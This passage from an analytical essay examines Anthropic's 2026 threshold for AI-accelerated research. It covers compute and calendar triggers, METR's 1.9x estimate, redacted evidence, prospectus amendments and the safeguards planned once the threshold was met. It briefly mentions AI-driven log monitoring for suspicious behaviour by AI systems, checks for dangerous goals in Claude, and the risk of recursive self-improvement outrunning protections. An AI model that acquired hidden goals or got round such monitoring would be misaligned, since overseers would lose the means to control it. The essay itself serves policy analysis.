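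The compute dates are calculated by counting every gain and assuming smooth growth. But Claude Mythos Preview was so far above the earlier trend that it alone would probably have triggered the compute clause in the spring. The current rule could also have required separate analyses of new models, but only if Anthropic judged them significantly more capable or their internal use significantly riskier.

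At the ordinary pace, the old compute clause would therefore have forced a review in mid-July, about a month before the calendar did. At the faster pace, and with prompt measurement, it would have forced one in late April, about three and a half months before the calendar did. If the share of work led by Claude rose evenly, it was about 12% in late April and 22% in mid-July. The April date would have been valuable because some of the security projects that Anthropic plans for this threshold will take a long time.

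Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, on the schedule set by the new rule. The report covered models up to 15 July. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction than before, according to ai.rud.is. Zinner quotes the report's finding that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2".

The disagreement was over how much less. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had seen the private version of the report. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97 and the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at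 both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

No available measurement, including test scores, is precise enough to reliably distinguish progress at 1.97 times the normal pace from progress at double the normal pace. In Anthropic's example, where normal growth is 9x a year, these paces give 76x and 81x a year.

It was also uncertain how much AI had contributed to the faster trend. Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors had caused the speed-up in 2025, but also believed that its models were a key reason the faster trend continued. Both can be true because, as Rodriguez points out, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration without explaining why it lasted. But the policy requires somebody to judge how much of the trend came from each cause, and a re-assessment trigger doesn't make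 that easier.

Both arguments are partly right. A schedule made Anthropic examine its research automation while the share was rising quickly, and this produced a document that METR could check. The more serious problem was interpreting the evidence, and an extra review in April would have had the same problem.

### The autumn of 2026

Over the following three months, Anthropic went from reporting less than a doubling to declaring that it had met the threshold. There was no 4x rule to prompt this, and most of the announcements came with product releases or a sale of shares.

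| Date | Judgement | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| September | A speed-up of at least 1.5x | Release of Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 26 October | Anthropic might recognise an acceleration only afterwards | Share prospectus |
| 2 November | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold | First amendment to the prospectus |
| 5 November | Progress about twice as fast as before | METR's outside assessment |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" | System card for that model |
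| 10 November | Anthropic has met the threshold, based on what it expects | Second amendment to the prospectus |
| 18 November | Anthropic has activated part of its policy | Press report on the eve of the share sale |

#### From 1.5x to 1.9x

According to thezvi, the September figure, a speed-up of "at least" 1.5x, came from the system card for Opus 5.5. That figure doesn't rule out a doubling, but Anthropic was not yet reporting one. The later system card for Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7x.

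METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then arrived at 1.9x. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this figure was higher than Haiku's because METR had added new models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that there were three such models, whose training runs finished between July and October.

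Looking only at the public models, thezvi concedes, one could argue that the Mythos models brought a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise not changed. The internal models made that much harder to believe. A trigger that fires at release would have left out this evidence, which was the most relevant, until the company released those models, and the delay would have grown if the company held them back for safety reasons.

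METR based its assessment on eleven weeks of access, about fifteen staff interviews and a wide range of internal data. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x instead of 1.9x. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. If that share is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the 1.9x estimate.

The estimate could be too high. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and a low baseline makes the same recent progress look like a larger acceleration. Anthropic's rule partly guards against a low baseline by using the fastest sustained rate in the past, but the company has to identify which earlier period was free of significant help from AI.

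Informal staff polls gave a far higher number. Employees with access to the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5. METR treated this as very weak evidence. The employees had put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. A trigger based on reported productivity would be easy to operate but would mostly measure employees' enthusiasm.

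The public can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies him as Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, so he has a central part in applying the policy.

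His argument is reasonable, but it creates a problem particular to research automation. The evidence that best shows why a company has sped up is also the most useful to its competitors, so outsiders are likely to see the least evidence when they most need to check the company's judgement.

#### What the prospectus revealed

Anthropic publicly filed the prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October. Zinner compared three versions of one paragraph. In the first, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it removed its statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and announced that it had met the threshold.

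Securities rules at least partly determined the dates of these disclosures. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains that the 2 November amendment added third-quarter results missing from the first filing, and that the older accounts would have become out of date on 13 November. Anthropic therefore had a financial reason to file around then, whatever its models were doing. A prospectus can also change because of comments from the regulator, new developments or a management decision, so the wording alone doesn't show what prompted the new safety judgement.

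METR's report may have contributed. It came out between the two amendments, and McCandlish wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. But Anthropic had been discussing the data with METR for weeks and had called the threshold possibly imminent three days before publication. It is just as possible that Anthropic and METR reached similar views from the same figures.

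In its filing, Anthropic formally based its finding that the threshold was met on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This is why it could declare the threshold met one day after stating in the system card that Mythos 5.2 did not appear to meet it.

The policy allows this because Anthropic can "observe or expect" a doubling. Zinner makes a good case for counting expectations, which in effect serve as a safety buffer. Faster research shows up in benchmarks only after it has produced better models, so a company that waits for the benchmarks to confirm a doubling will prepare too late.

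But a forecast is harder to check than a test result. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR listed forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not publish. Anyone who doubted the determination, or thought it should have come months earlier, had no public figures to check it against.

The reporting rules also leave a gap for this threshold. The 30-day deadline for internal models depends on a finding about a model already in use, so a determination about expected models may not trigger it. Anthropic promised further reports, but on a literal reading of the policy, it could announce such a determination without owing a separate analysis until the next scheduled Risk Report.

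#### What meeting the threshold set in motion

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its policy, according to the Swedish news article *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026). This probably refers to the threshold that Anthropic had declared met by 10 November. The policy sets out what the company plans to do when that threshold is met.

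Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of whether Claude has acquired dangerous goals. These projects can't be started and finished within days of a determination. If Anthropic recognises an acceleration only afterwards, as it admits it has done, the faster research may be well under way before the protections are ready.

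The timing also drew criticism from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, which published a statement the same day condemning Anthropic's pursuit of self-improving AI. Its chair, Max Tegmark, claimed that Anthropic's leaders warn the public about uncontrollable systems while presenting recursive self-improvement to investors as a competitive advantage. This is an opponent's account, but the ambiguity he identifies is real, because investors can read a prospectus that describes AI doubling the pace of research as a selling point as well as a warning.

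Anthropic's own statements suggested more restraint. UA.News reports that the company did not expect to be able to use Claude safely to design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. The pause in general releases followed on 30 November.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. This would restrict the pace of research itself, whereas a trigger allows any pace as long as the assessments keep up. A speed limit would still need an agreed measure of a company's pace, and in the autumn of 2026 the estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.3x to 3x.
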